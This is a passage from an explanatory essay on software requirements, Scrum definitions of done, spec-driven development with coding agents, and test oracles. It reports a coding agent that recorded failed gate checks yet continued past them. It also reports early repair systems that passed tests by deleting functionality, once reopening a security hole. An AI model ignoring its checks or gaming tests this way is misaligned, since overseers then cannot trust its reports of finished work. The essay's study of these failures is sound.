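The NaPiRE survey has rough equivalents for four of these kinds, but its list had no item for a requirement that is clear but wrong. The closest item, which 25% of respondents named, was stakeholders having trouble separating what they need from a solution they already know. An example is the shop owner who asked for a button when a yearly email might have been enough. The survey may therefore underestimate how common wrong requirements are.

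Customers and developers often disagree about whether a requirement was missing or has changed. A customer who asks for cancelled items to appear in the file may say that this was always obvious, while the programmer calls it a new request. Under a fixed-price contract, the answer can decide who pays. NaPiRE's respondents most often attributed moving targets to changing business needs (about 15% of the causes they gave), followed closely by customers who didn't know what they wanted (13%). In the second case, the need may have existed from the start, which would make the requirement missing rather than changed.

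## Can requirements be complete before the work begins?

Many of the failures in the surveys and error records began with a need that nobody had written down. Several well-known software engineers have argued that the obvious remedy, writing everything down before anyone starts building, is impossible.

Whether they are right depends on what "complete" means. *A Rational Design Process* (Parnas and Clements, 1986) calls a requirements document complete if any product that satisfies every statement in it would be acceptable. The request for "a button that lets customers download their orders" fails this test, because a button that downloads a file with the wrong totals would satisfy the request. The document can still leave out details that don't affect whether the product is acceptable, such as the button's colour if the shop owner would accept any colour.

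### What people learn by building

Swartout and Balzer (1982) argued in *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* that engineers have to develop the specification and the code together, because building the system reveals what the specification should have contained. They opposed the view that engineers should finish the specification before they start on the code.

This could happen to the shop in at least two ways. The server may be too slow to export ten years of orders while the customer waits, so the shop has to limit the period or email the file later. Or the programmer may pick a spreadsheet library that can also add up the tax on each order, and the owner may realise that accountants would want that. In both cases, the specification changes because of something the programmer learned while working. But a programmer who already knew the server and the library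 could have raised both points on the first day, so the argument is stronger for a new kind of software than for one that has been built many times, such as an online shop.

Parnas and Clements give seven reasons why no project moves in an orderly way from requirements to finished design. Only two concern the requirements themselves. First, clients don't know exactly what they want and can't tell developers everything they know. Second, outside events change the project while it is under way. The other five would apply even if the requirements were perfect. Developers discover facts that invalidate their design, can't keep every detail in mind, make mistakes, bring favourite ideas from earlier projects, and reuse software written for another purpose. Parnas and Clements conclude that no system has ever been developed in the ideal way and that probably none ever will be. They draw on their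 experience as engineers and present no data.

In *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Frederick Brooks (1986) argues that a client, even with an engineer's help, cannot specify a modern software product exactly before trying some versions of it. He calls deciding what to build the hardest part of building software. Clients usually don't know which questions they need to answer, and it is hard to imagine from a description how a complex program will behave.

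Another part of Brooks's essay has aged badly. He doubted that computers could generate ordinary programs from a statement of the problem, because somebody usually has to specify the solution method too. He made exceptions for areas like sorting, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts already know many methods. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), five AI coding systems wrote 69 versions of one program in Python, Rust or Pascal. The researchers supplied 15 examples of inputs and outputs and a routine for comparing numbers, but suggested no algorithm. They still had to decide what the program should do, which Brooks considered the hardest part.

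Brooks's remedy is to build a *prototype*, a rough version that performs the main functions so that the client can try them. Prototypes typically don't try to handle exceptions or invalid inputs, so a prototype of the export would probably miss the café with 3,500 orders.

The trial run may not need to be a program. Berry and Wing (1984) noticed that teams had produced good software both by writing a specification first and by building a prototype first. They suggest, only as a possible explanation, that both approaches work because the team is then going through the problem for the second time when it writes the implementation. If so, careful thought on paper would remove much of the ignorance that Brooks describes.

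### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Some of what clients can't tell developers is *tacit knowledge*, which people use without being able to state it. An experienced support worker may sense that a polite caller is about to close their account but be unable to say how she knows. Watching her work would reveal some of this knowledge. She could also judge the agent's work, which would be finished when she approved its replies to 50 recorded calls. This completion condition is usable even though nobody has written down her standards, but the agent can't apply it alone, and she may be no more consistent than the software maintainers in METR's study.

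People also say they will know what they want when they see it. Sometimes they already had the need but couldn't describe it, so an earlier mock-up would have revealed it. In other cases, seeing the product gives them a new idea. An owner who sees the export working may want one for suppliers too, and no interview could have uncovered that wish because it didn't exist yet.

### Lehman's three types of program

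Meir Lehman studied programming practices at IBM in the late 1960s. In *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws*, Godfrey and German contrast his views with those of Edsger Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to start from a precise specification and transform it step by step into a correct program. Lehman saw the value of this approach but thought it impractical for most industrial software. In 1980 he divided programs into three types according to what makes them acceptable.

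**S-type** programs have a formal specification that completely defines what they must do. One of Lehman's examples, listed in Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), is the eight queens puzzle, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. Checking a solution means examining only 28 pairs of queens. Programmers may later make the program faster or clearer, but they can't change which outputs go with which inputs. Anyone who wants nine queens on a larger board is asking for a different program. The completion condition is therefore fixed by definition, though a program that meets it may still be of no use to anyone.

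**P-type** programs solve a real problem by approximation. Lehman's example is chess. The rules are exact, and in principle there is an exact method for choosing a move, which is to work out every game that could follow and then reason backwards, assuming both players choose well. There are far too many possible games for this, so a practical program takes shortcuts, and people judge it by how well it plays. Someone has to decide how well it must play, and may want to raise that standard when opponents improve. Part of a problem can also move closer to S-type, as happened in chess when computers worked out the best moves exactly for positions with seven or fewer pieces.

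Most P-type problems are harder to state precisely than chess. Colyer's (2020) *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, a summary of Lehman's paper of the same name, quotes Lehman's view that the problem statement generally can't be precise and partly reflects the analyst's personal viewpoint.

**E-type** programs carry out a human or social activity and become part of it. Stock trading is one example. Suppose a program buys shares that it predicts will rise. Its purchases push the price up, and other traders notice and change their strategies. The programmers studied the market before their program was trading in it, so the program would need a model of its own effects to predict prices well. As Colyer explains, a proof that an E-type program is correct may be worthless, while a program that violates its specification may be quite satisfactory.

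Lehman also proposed several "laws" of software evolution, which have a weaker basis. Godfrey and German report that critics found little solid evidence for them, and that later studies contradicted some. The most doubtful laws predict regular patterns, such as a constant rate of work. They came mostly from large systems built by tightly organised teams, and fit open-source projects badly. Lehman and Ramil (2003), in *Software Evolution*, concede that people may question the details, but maintain that the laws describe market and organisational forces that individual engineers can't control.

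The three types depend on the claim that software in real use needs to keep changing. They don't require a constant rate of work, which is much harder to believe. Brooks says that people who like a program try it on jobs at the edge of what it was for, and then ask for more. Godfrey and German give the example of virtual machines, originally a way to run software for several operating systems on one computer. People now also use them to study malware and to reproduce scientific experiments.

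According to Colyer, Lehman thought that engineers could always divide a P-type or E-type system into smaller parts until each was an S-type program. This is encouraging for delegation, since an agent could take the parts one at a time, each with a fixed completion condition. But somebody has to choose the parts and judge whether they add up to something useful. For example, "Give accountants what they need" can't be an S-type task, although a smaller part of it, such as "Write one row for each item ordered from this account", can be.

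### Sorting six delegated tasks

Lehman classified programs by what would make the result acceptable, and any task given to an AI system can be classified the same way. Here is one way to sort six such tasks.

| Task | Type | Why the sorting is doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a theorem stated in formal language | S | The formal statement may not match what the mathematician meant |
| Rewrite a program in another language, keeping its behaviour | S | Nobody may want to keep the old program's bugs |
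| Plan a day's routes for delivery vans | P | A large enough fleet affects the traffic it is trying to avoid |
| Translate a contract | P | The wording may later decide a dispute |
| Fix a reported bug | Unclear | A failing test makes it look S-type, but some users may rely on the bug |
| Run a support desk | E | One day's messages under fixed rules are closer to P |

The theorem is the clearest case, because a proof checker can accept or reject the proof regardless of why anyone wanted it. An accepted proof may still disappoint a mathematician who hoped for insight into a wider problem, but in that case proving the theorem was only part of the task.

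A contract doesn't change while someone translates it, which removes one difficulty. The translation is still an approximation, because a legal term in one country may have no exact equivalent in another, so a bilingual lawyer has to judge whether the translation is close enough. If both versions have legal force, the translation also becomes part of the relationship it describes. That makes the task partly E-type, though the translation's effects on the relationship may take years to appear.

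The support desk's work has no final result. If replies become quick and pleasant, customers may send questions they used to look up themselves, and the company may stop updating its help pages. An owner can put a time limit on the work or define a smaller task, such as answering Tuesday's messages under Tuesday's refund policy. A task's type therefore depends partly on where the requester draws its boundary and how long it runs.

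### Where fixed requirements work

Fixed requirements have a better record than Brooks's argument suggests, at least in some settings. In the *waterfall model*, a team settles the requirements first and then works through design, coding and testing in order. Saravanos cites a 2020 Project Management Institute survey in which 56% of organisations still used traditional approaches of this kind, and argues that they suit projects with stable, well-understood requirements and a strong need for documentation. But their popularity doesn't show that the requirements were complete. Winston Royce, whose 1970 paper is usually credited with the model, recommended going through development at least twice, with the first pass as an early simulation of the product.

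A domain's stability depends on what the assumptions about it cover. Van Lamsweerde distinguishes properties that follow from natural laws, hypotheses about conditions of use, and expectations about what people will do. The hypotheses and expectations tend to change more as the world does. A lift controller relies heavily on physics, so its requirements can last for decades. The clinic's reminder system relies on patients' phone habits, so its requirements may need to change sooner.

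A fixed-price contract can freeze the scope whether or not the domain is stable. Brooks thinks this way of buying software wrongly assumes that a client can specify a satisfactory system, collect bids and have it built. But a frozen scope protects the supplier from endless requests and the client from an open-ended bill. The drawback is that work can pass under the contract and still not succeed.

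Standards and protocols are a better case for completeness. Two programs written by strangers can exchange data if both follow the same protocol, which is most of what people need from a protocol. The 1981 specification of TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, remained official until 2022, when a new document incorporating decades of corrections replaced it. Even a good standard needs corrections, but programmers can work to a numbered version in the meantime.

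An existing system can also serve as a specification. Brooks calls "make it work like the old one" too simple an instruction for replacing a manual procedure, because nobody wants exactly that. When the old system is a program, however, engineers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the outputs, which checks thousands of behaviours that nobody thought to specify. They still have to decide which of the old behaviours were mistakes.

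### Ignorance and change

Most of the arguments from Swartout and Balzer, Parnas and Clements, and Brooks concern missing information that somebody could find. The server's speed, the café's order history and the accountants' preferred format all exist before the work begins. Finding them out takes time, and the easiest way may be to build something and watch people use it. An AI agent that can produce a rough version in an hour makes this much easier. Some tacit knowledge will stay unwritten, but the people who have it can still judge the result. Parnas and Clements advise marking missing information in the document so that a programmer doesn't fill the gap by accident.

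A complete requirement can still go out of date within days if outside conditions change. Parnas and Clements recommend listing likely changes, which helps programmers make the affected parts easy to alter. Short tasks also help, because an agent that builds the export in an afternoon is unlikely to encounter a new tax rule halfway through. But the shop's customers will use the export for years, so limiting the time spent building it does little about later changes.

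Changes that the software itself causes are the hardest to plan for. Once customers can download their orders in seconds, their accountants may start asking for the file every month instead of every January, in a format that suits monthly accounts. Nobody could discover that requirement by interviewing accountants beforehand, because they would not have started asking for monthly files until the download feature existed.

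## How do agile teams decide that work is done?

Because agile teams expect requirements to change, they agree on a completion condition for only a few weeks of work at a time. They build that much, show it to people who will use it, and then decide what to do next. If accountants start asking the online shop in March for monthly files, the team adds the request to a list of pending work, and the programmers may finish it by April.

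In Scrum, as Schwaber and Sutherland describe it in *The 2020 Scrum Guide*, teams work in *Sprints*, fixed periods of a month or less. One person, the *product owner*, keeps the *product backlog*, an ordered list of possible improvements. At the start of a Sprint, the developers discuss the list with the product owner and choose the items they expect to finish. They meet for 15 minutes a day to adjust their plan. When the Sprint ends, they show the results to customers and managers, then discuss how the work went and whether to change their definition of done.

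Each Sprint should produce an *Increment*, a usable addition to the product. The definition of done describes an Increment that "meets the quality measures required for the product". Unfinished items don't count, and the team can't present them at the end-of-Sprint review.

Schwaber and Sutherland call Scrum "purposefully incomplete". They never mention acceptance criteria or give the product owner a formal step for accepting or rejecting work. Many teams add both. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) recommends at least one acceptance criterion for every item.

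### Acceptance criteria for the download button

Suppose the shop owner acts as product owner and answers the six questions about the download button. In the "given, when, then" pattern, the answers might look like this:

| Question | Given | When | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which orders? | A customer bought a lamp in 2024 and a chair in 2025, and the chair has not shipped | The customer chooses 2025 and presses the button | The file lists the chair, marked "not shipped", and leaves out the lamp |
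| What format? | A customer has ordered two items | The customer presses the button | The browser saves a spreadsheet with one row per item, showing date, order number, price, tax and status |
| Cancelled items? | A customer ordered items for €20 and €30, then cancelled the second | The customer presses the button | The file lists both, marks the second "cancelled" and gives a total of €20 |
| Which time zone? | A customer in Lisbon ordered at ten past midnight on 1 January 2026, Lisbon time | The customer chooses 2025 and presses the button | The file leaves the order out |
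| How large? | A café has 3,500 orders | The café's owner chooses "all years" and presses the button | The page confirms the request, and a link to the file arrives by email within ten minutes |
| Whose data? | Ana and Ben share a company account | Ben presses the button | The file lists only the orders Ben placed |

A program that dates orders by Chicago time will fail the Lisbon example. But each row is only one example, so a program that uses Lisbon time for everybody would pass that example and still get the year wrong for some customers in Auckland. The table also has no row for goods that customers return after delivery, because nobody thought of them.

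The last row keeps Ana's home address private, but the company's accountant needs a record of everything the company bought. Ben's file passes the test but gives the wrong total for the tax return.

### A definition of done for the shop

Colleagues can mean different things by "done". Shore and Warden (2021), in *Done Done*, tell an invented story about a programmer who announces after half a day that a feature is done. A colleague wants to show it to clients straight away, but the programmer has only written the code. Testing it and fitting it into the rest of the product will take a few more days.

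Their example of a definition of done has ten lines, ending with the customer's agreement that the item is finished. Here is a shorter one for the shop, with an example of what each line would catch and miss:

| Line | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| A test for every acceptance criterion passes | Cancelled items at full price | Returned goods, which no criterion mentions |
| The shop's whole test suite passes | A change that breaks the checkout | Damage to a page that has no tests |
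| Another programmer has reviewed the code | A flaw that lets strangers download someone's orders | A column that accountants need and programmers don't know about |
| The feature works from button to file on a copy of the live site | A button that nobody connected to the export | Slowness when thousands of customers use it in January |
| Someone has tried the feature with a screen reader | A button that blind customers can't find | A file that confuses everyone |
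| The help pages describe the feature | Old instructions telling customers to phone | Customers who never read the help pages |
| The team has fixed every known bug or listed it separately | A fault the programmer meant to fix later | Faults that nobody has noticed |
| The owner has tried the feature and accepted it | Wording the owner wouldn't want customers to see | Problems that only an accountant would spot |

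This list is fairly typical. *On the Benefits And Problems Related to Using Definition of Done* (Kopczyńska, Ochodek and colleagues, 2022) analysed definitions shared by 24 practitioners. The 143 items most often covered tests, code review, acceptance criteria and documentation.

### What practitioners report

Research on definitions of done is thin. Kopczyńska and colleagues describe two studies by Silva and colleagues, who found only eight relevant papers in a review and called for better evidence. They also surveyed 20 practitioners, 80% of whom had a written definition.

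A 2020 survey by Kopczyńska and colleagues collected complete answers from 137 practitioners in 45 countries. The definition of done was considered at least "rather valuable" to their project by 93%, including 64% who considered it "definitely valuable". Nearly all said it helped them finish items completely (93%) and assure quality (92%), but only 32% said it reduced manual testing. The respondents were probably more enthusiastic than average, because the researchers recruited through personal contacts and online groups for agile practitioners, and about half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. The researchers also didn't measure whether the respondents' software was better.

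The same respondents reported many problems. The table shows the five most frequent, followed by the other four that they rated most serious.

| Problem with the definition of done | Had the problem | Called its impact significant |
|---|---|---|
| Items were difficult or slow to implement | 77% | 33% |
| Team members understood it differently | 76% | 40% |
| Items were difficult or slow to verify | 75% | 27% |
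| It was hard to write one for general use, such as across an organisation | 71% | 40% |
| Items were imprecise | 70% | 47% |
| Items were missing | 66% | 44% |
| The team and stakeholders had trouble agreeing on it | 55% | 45% |
| Items were out of date | 55% | 44% |
| Nobody had written it down | 47% | 48% |

The paper defines both percentages as shares of everyone who gave an opinion. That can't be right for the bottom row, because it would mean more people suffered significantly from the problem than had it. The second percentage is probably a share of those who had the problem. If so, imprecise items did significant harm in about a third of projects, more than any other problem on the full list of 19.

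According to the paper's summary, every second project struggles with definitions of done that are infeasible, incorrect, unavailable or "creeping" (growing uncontrollably). Between 46% and 52% of respondents reported each of these problems. They are the four least common problems on the list, and the percentages include cases where the problem did little harm.

### Why an imperfect checklist can work

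A definition of done can be a useful completion condition even though it is often vague and team members interpret it differently, partly because people who share a lot of context fill the gaps. A programmer at the shop who reads "the help pages describe the feature" knows which pages customers use. If she notices that no acceptance criterion covers returned goods, she can ask the owner, and Scrum allows them to clarify and renegotiate the scope during a Sprint. Of the 23 respondents who told Kopczyńska and colleagues how they had solved problems with their definition, 11 said that the team worked them out. One wrote, "It's just a matter of sitting down with the team."

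The other reason is that a mistake often wastes only one short cycle of work. If the owner sees at the review that the file lists cancelled items at full price, the shop has lost at most a few weeks' work. Schwaber and Sutherland give this as a reason to use shorter Sprints.

Sprints limit the damage from a mistake only if somebody notices it. An export finished in March may not get much use until accountants open the files in January, so a missing column could go unnoticed for ten months. Some mistakes, such as sending home addresses to the wrong person, also do harm that the next Sprint can't undo.

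This explanation fits the survey, but the survey didn't test it. A good test would give the same checklist to workers who can't draw on the team's shared knowledge. Delegating to a coding agent is a rough version of this test. The cycle is even shorter, perhaps an hour, but the agent hasn't spent years listening to the shop's customers. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (Claudino, Xing and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to make a database query "fast". A colleague will probably ask how fast and under what workload, while an agent may make its own assumptions and return code that appears to meet the request.

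### Writing the context down for an agent

In *spec-driven development*, a person and an agent produce a specification, a plan and a list of tasks before the agent writes any code. GitHub's Spec Kit has four stages: specify, plan, tasks and implement. Amazon's Kiro separates requirements, design and tasks. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public code repositories, almost all of them first saved in 2025 or 2026.

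Some of these files look a lot like the shop's acceptance criteria. In one repository that Claudino and colleagues examined, all 21 scenarios used the given-when-then pattern. But many files are specifications only in a loose sense. In a sample of active, popular repositories, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% also contain details of how to build the software, and these go out of date when programmers reorganise the code.

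Many workflows put a *gate* between stages, where a person or another agent must approve the work before it continues. In *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, Pandey describes how this works at Salesforce. The agent starts with a specification that includes its assumptions and unresolved questions. It looks up any answers that are in the code or documentation, and a person decides the questions that need judgement. The agent then turns the success criteria into tests and fills in a table linking each criterion to the code and evidence for it. Other agents look for faults, and a final judging agent can overturn a pass but not a failure.

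*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar idea of "done", in which the agent hands over a bundle of evidence and each piece corresponds to a clause of the specification.

Pandey's example is a control that disconnects part of a mobile app from its data. A person had to answer only one question, whether disconnecting should clear the whole value or keep any fixed part of it. The team chose to clear everything. This contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the criteria and tests had to change before the agent continued. For the download button, the agent could look up which spreadsheet library the shop already uses, but the owner would have to decide whether Ben can see Ana's orders. This division of labour is sensible, but it relies on the agent recognising that a question is open, and Pandey's example is a company's own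 account of a success.

Ordinary practice is less strict. Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development. Most of the other 13 read only parts of specifications or left the review to other agents, and nearly everyone relied on tests that agents had written. When one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. If an agent takes "their orders" to mean the whole company's orders, it will write a test that requires Ben's file to contain Ana's address, and the test will pass. Agarwal and colleagues therefore advise people to write or approve the acceptance criteria even when agents produce everything else.

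Writing a good specification can take many rounds. Abenhaim (2026), in *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent*, had an agent plan a major change to a program of about 717,000 lines and then repeatedly check the plan against the code. The plan went through 14 cycles, averaging 35 minutes each, and about 85 corrections before a check found nothing more to fix. The number of affected files grew from 110 to 160. Correcting the plan took less work than discovering the same files halfway through the change would have, but the checks could only reveal facts that were in the code.

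### Do agents respect the gates?

A gate is only useful if work stops when a check fails. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) analysed nine features they had built with a gated workflow in which the AI model carried out most of the controls itself. After each group of tasks, a coordinating agent checked whether any files had changed that the tasks hadn't listed, and it was supposed to stop if they had. It recorded such changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped in only four of those 11. This shows that an agent can record a failed check and carry on, but it isn't evidence of widespread damage, because many of the changes came from the researchers' own requests.

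Following a whole checklist is also much harder than following one line of it. The *ANCHOR* benchmark (2026) gives coding agents rules about matters such as which files to change, what order to work in and what to report. According to Abdo and Brom, the best system followed 70.1% of individual rules, but only 19.0% of tasks met every rule. If an agent followed each line of the shop's definition of done 70% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all eight about 6% of the time. Programs can check some of the lines, such as whether the tests pass, and block the work's release until those lines are met.

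A Scrum.org post, *The "Definition of Done" for AI Agents* (2026), suggests extra items for products that contain agents, including a similarity score above 90% on a set of example answers, a limit such as five steps or $2 per task, and a handover to a person when the agent isn't confident. The post gives no evidence for these numbers.

### Do written specifications improve the results?

Most practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' interviews said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that the method took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for). After months of use, the team couldn't prove that the method had improved the code.

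Claudino and colleagues scored the specifications in 114 repositories. In the top-scoring third, 11.8% of saved changes were bug fixes, compared with 20.4% in the bottom third. The number of bugs per thousand lines was nearly the same in both groups. The top third also had a median of 12.5 contributors, compared with 3 in the bottom third, and larger projects may differ in many other ways.

There is a little controlled evidence. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, gave agents 32 features to build, and another AI model rated the results from 1 to 5. Agents given 40 minutes to go straight to the code averaged 3.46, while those given 90 minutes to follow all of Spec Kit's stages averaged only 3.51. Adding checks of the documents against the existing code raised the average to 3.66. But when people compared results from six tasks without knowing which version produced them, they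 cast 19 votes for the version without these checks, 8 for the version with them and 33 for a tie.

*CodeSpec* (2026) reports a larger effect for specifications that a computer can run as checks. Removing these specifications from its system cut the pass rate from 70.7% to 62.6%, but the number of completed tasks fell only from nine to seven.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative experiment, in *SWE-Proof*. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. In some runs, the agent wrote or received a specification in EARS, a requirements format with sentence patterns such as "when this happens, the system shall do that". The researchers ran hidden tests on the agent's fixes, then had other AI models look for inputs on which a fix behaved differently from the known correct one.

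| What the agent worked from | Passed the hidden tests | Also survived the search for differences |
|---|---|---|
| The issue report alone | 85.0% | 58.2% |
| The report and a specification it wrote itself | 84.2% | 57.2% |
| The report and a correct specification | 97.8% | 80.0% |

Writing its own specification didn't help the agent, which makes sense because it gained no new information. A correct specification helped a great deal, partly because it showed where the fix belonged. Agents that received only the location passed 88.2% of the time. The correct specifications came from an AI pipeline that had access to the known fix and the hidden tests, which a shop owner asking for a new feature doesn't have.

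No person answered questions in this experiment, and Taghavi and Bhavani's system approved every plan automatically. So neither experiment includes the step where the owner reads the draft, sees that Ben's file omits half the company's purchases and corrects it. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from making people work out what they want before they delegate. They propose comparing three groups of agents: those that receive a specification their requester wrote, those that aren't shown the one their requester wrote, and those whose requester never wrote one.

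## Do passing tests show that a task is complete?

A coding agent's task usually counts as complete when the tests pass. But in Ma and colleagues' experiment, when agents had only the issue report, nearly a third of the fixes that passed the hidden tests behaved differently from the known correct fix on some other input.

A test runs a program on an input and then checks the output, and mistakes can get through at either step. Nobody can try every input, and even a test suite that runs every line of a program leaves most inputs untried. Checking the output requires knowing what it should have been. In software engineering, a *test oracle* is whatever is used to decide whether a test's output is correct, and the difficulty of finding a good one is called the *test oracle problem*.

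### Where the right answer comes from

Elaine Weyuker described an extreme form of the problem in a 1982 paper on "non-testable" programs. People write these programs to find an answer they don't know, so they have nothing to compare the output with. The online shop has a mild version. The owner can check an exported total by adding up twelve orders by hand, but won't do that for the café's 3,500.

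*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 by the type of oracle they deal with. A small bug from *Intramorphic Testing* (Rigger and Su, 2022) helps show how the types differ. A sorting program should turn the list 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but a mistake in one line makes it return 1, 2, 1.

A *specified* oracle (317 publications) compares the output with a formal specification. For sorting, the specification could require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. The output 1, 2, 1 fails both requirements. Most programs have no formal specification, though, and an existing one may leave out behaviour that matters.

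A *derived* oracle (245 publications) gets the answer from another source, such as the documentation, an earlier version of the program or another program that does the same job. Rigger and Su run the list through two other sorting programs and compare the results. A difference shows that at least one program is wrong, but programs with the same mistake will give the same wrong result.

An *implicit* oracle (76 publications) relies on certain events, such as crashes, almost always being faults. It works on nearly any program and needs no information about the program's purpose. It would miss the sorting bug because the program finishes normally.

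If none of these is available, a person has to check the output. The remaining 56 publications deal with this case, mostly by trying to reduce the checking required. Anyone would notice that the 3 has disappeared from the list, but people are less reliable with subtler errors. Barr and colleagues cite a study in which people checked rules that a tool had inferred from the behaviour of Java programs. The participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules.

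Any of these oracles can pass wrong work or fail correct work. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the first error a miss and the second a false alarm. Barr and colleagues express the same distinction in logic. Let $G(a)$ mean that behaviour $a$ is correct, and $D(a)$ that the oracle accepts it. The oracle is *sound* if $D(a) \Rightarrow G(a)$, which rules out misses, and *complete* if $G(a) \Rightarrow D(a)$, which rules out false alarms. In general, no test oracle can be both.

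Language models can now act as oracles too, but they also need a source for the expected results. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) reviewed 83 such oracles and found that 35 relied mainly on a written description of the intended behaviour, 17 on existing code or tests, 17 on the model's own knowledge and 7 on people. An oracle that relies on existing code will tend to accept that code's bugs. The model's own knowledge won't include the fact that this shop's accountants want cancelled items in the file.

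### Testing without knowing the answer

Testers can sometimes find a bug without knowing the correct output for any input. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes running the program again on a related input and checking whether the two outputs are related as a correct program's would be.

The standard example is a program that calculates sines. Suppose it returns −0.5365 for the sine of 12, with the angle in radians. Few people could say whether this is right. But the sine of an angle is the height of a point on a circle of radius 1, and the points at angles $x$ and $\pi - x$ are mirror images, left to right, at the same height. So for every $x$,

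$$\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$$

The tester runs the program again on $\pi - 12$, which is about −8.858. If the second output differs from the first, −0.5365, by more than rounding error, the program has a bug, and the tester has found it without knowing the correct value of either sine.

In *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues give an example in degrees, where the rule becomes $\sin(x) = \sin(180 - x)$. A program returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees and 0.8402 for 122.7 degrees. These should be equal, so at least one is wrong, though the rule doesn't show which. They also describe a faulty sine program that gave correct answers for five angles whose sines are well known. When they checked ten such rules starting from each of the five angles, the program violated between two and seven of them each time. Some rules were never violated, so it is better to use several.

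Rules like this are called *metamorphic relations*, and they don't have to be equations. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a search engine, which shouldn't find more pages when the user adds a keyword. For a program that finds the shortest route on a map of two-way roads, swapping the start and the destination shouldn't change the distance. *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) applies metamorphic testing to programs that calculate with encrypted data, where working out the correct output is often impractical.

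A program can satisfy a metamorphic relation and still be wrong. For example, a sine function that returns 0 for every angle satisfies $\sin(x) = \sin(\pi - x)$. For the download button, a good relation is that every order in the "all years" file appears in exactly one of the yearly files. Checking this would catch an export that starts the year at midnight in Lisbon and ends it at midnight in Chicago, because orders from the hours in between would appear in two files. An export that uses Chicago time throughout would pass but still put some Lisbon customers' orders in the wrong year.

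### How much a pass is worth

How far to trust a pass depends on the tests and also on how often the work is correct in the first place. Let $p$ be the share of all finished work that is correct, $a$ the share of correct work that passes the tests, and $b$ the share of wrong work that passes. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a piece of work is correct, given that it passed, is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

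Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents produce 100 versions of the export and 60 are correct. All 60 pass the tests, but so do 12 of the 40 wrong versions (30%), so 83% of the 72 passing versions are correct. If only 20 of the 100 were correct, the same tests would pass those 20 and 24 wrong ones, so a passing version would probably be wrong.

The next table gives the chance that passing work is correct for other invented values, assuming that all correct work passes.

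| Share of all work that is correct | Tests pass 30% of wrong work | Tests pass 10% of wrong work | Tests pass 1% of wrong work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83% | 94% | 99% |
| 20% | 45% | 71% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9% |

The bottom row describes a system that tries thousands of changes almost blindly and keeps whatever passes. Tests that would be excellent for checking a competent programmer's work are nearly useless for checking that system's output. More generally, letting an agent retry until the tests pass makes a pass more likely, but if the attempts are independent, it doesn't make the pass more trustworthy.

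A pass is also weaker evidence of correctness when tests reject correct work. If the tests in the first example also rejected a third of the correct versions, 40 correct and 12 wrong versions would pass, and the share of passing versions that are correct would fall from 83% to 77%. Of the 48 versions that failed, 20 would be correct.

Estimating $b$ is the hard part, because someone has to check passing work by another method. For example, the shop could ask an accountant to examine 20 files that passed.

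### Automatic repair before language models

The bottom row of the table resembles what happened with early automatic bug-repair programs. Three of these, GenProg, RSRepair and AE, changed a faulty program and kept any patch that passed the test suite. Their developers had reported impressive results, including GenProg's repair of 55 of 105 bugs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, reran the tests and then examined each patch that passed:

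| System | Patches checked | Gave correct outputs for the test inputs | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 |

Most of the patches did not produce correct outputs even for the test inputs. They had passed the original tests because many of those tests checked only that the program finished without reporting an error. This was true of 73 of the 78 test scripts for libtiff, a library for image files. In the tests of the PHP programming language, the patched version of PHP also ran the script that checked the results. A bad enough patch could crash this script, and the system counted the crash as a pass.

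Even among the 181 patches that gave correct outputs for the test inputs, only 12 (about 7%) were correct. Qi and colleagues had a test case that exposed the fault in every incorrect patch. Of the 181 patches, 163 amounted to deleting some of the program's functions or exiting them early. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so removing the feature was enough to pass. In one case, the systems removed a faulty safety check from libtiff, which brought back a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

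The researchers then built Kali, a repair system that could only remove functionality. It found correct patches for three bugs, at least as many as any of the other systems.

Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with better tests. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong, and after they added tests to catch those, it produced no patches. They take this as evidence that stronger tests don't help a system like GenProg find correct repairs, either because its search doesn't include them or because it can't find them efficiently. But for anyone using tests to decide whether a task is complete, no patch is much better than a wrong one that passes.

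The same test suites had been adequate for human developers, who understood the program more broadly and wanted it to work. A programmer who finds a faulty safety check will usually repair it even if no test requires it, because she knows why it is there. Current AI models also know what safety checks are for, so we can't use the 7% to estimate how often their passing patches are correct.

### What project maintainers accept

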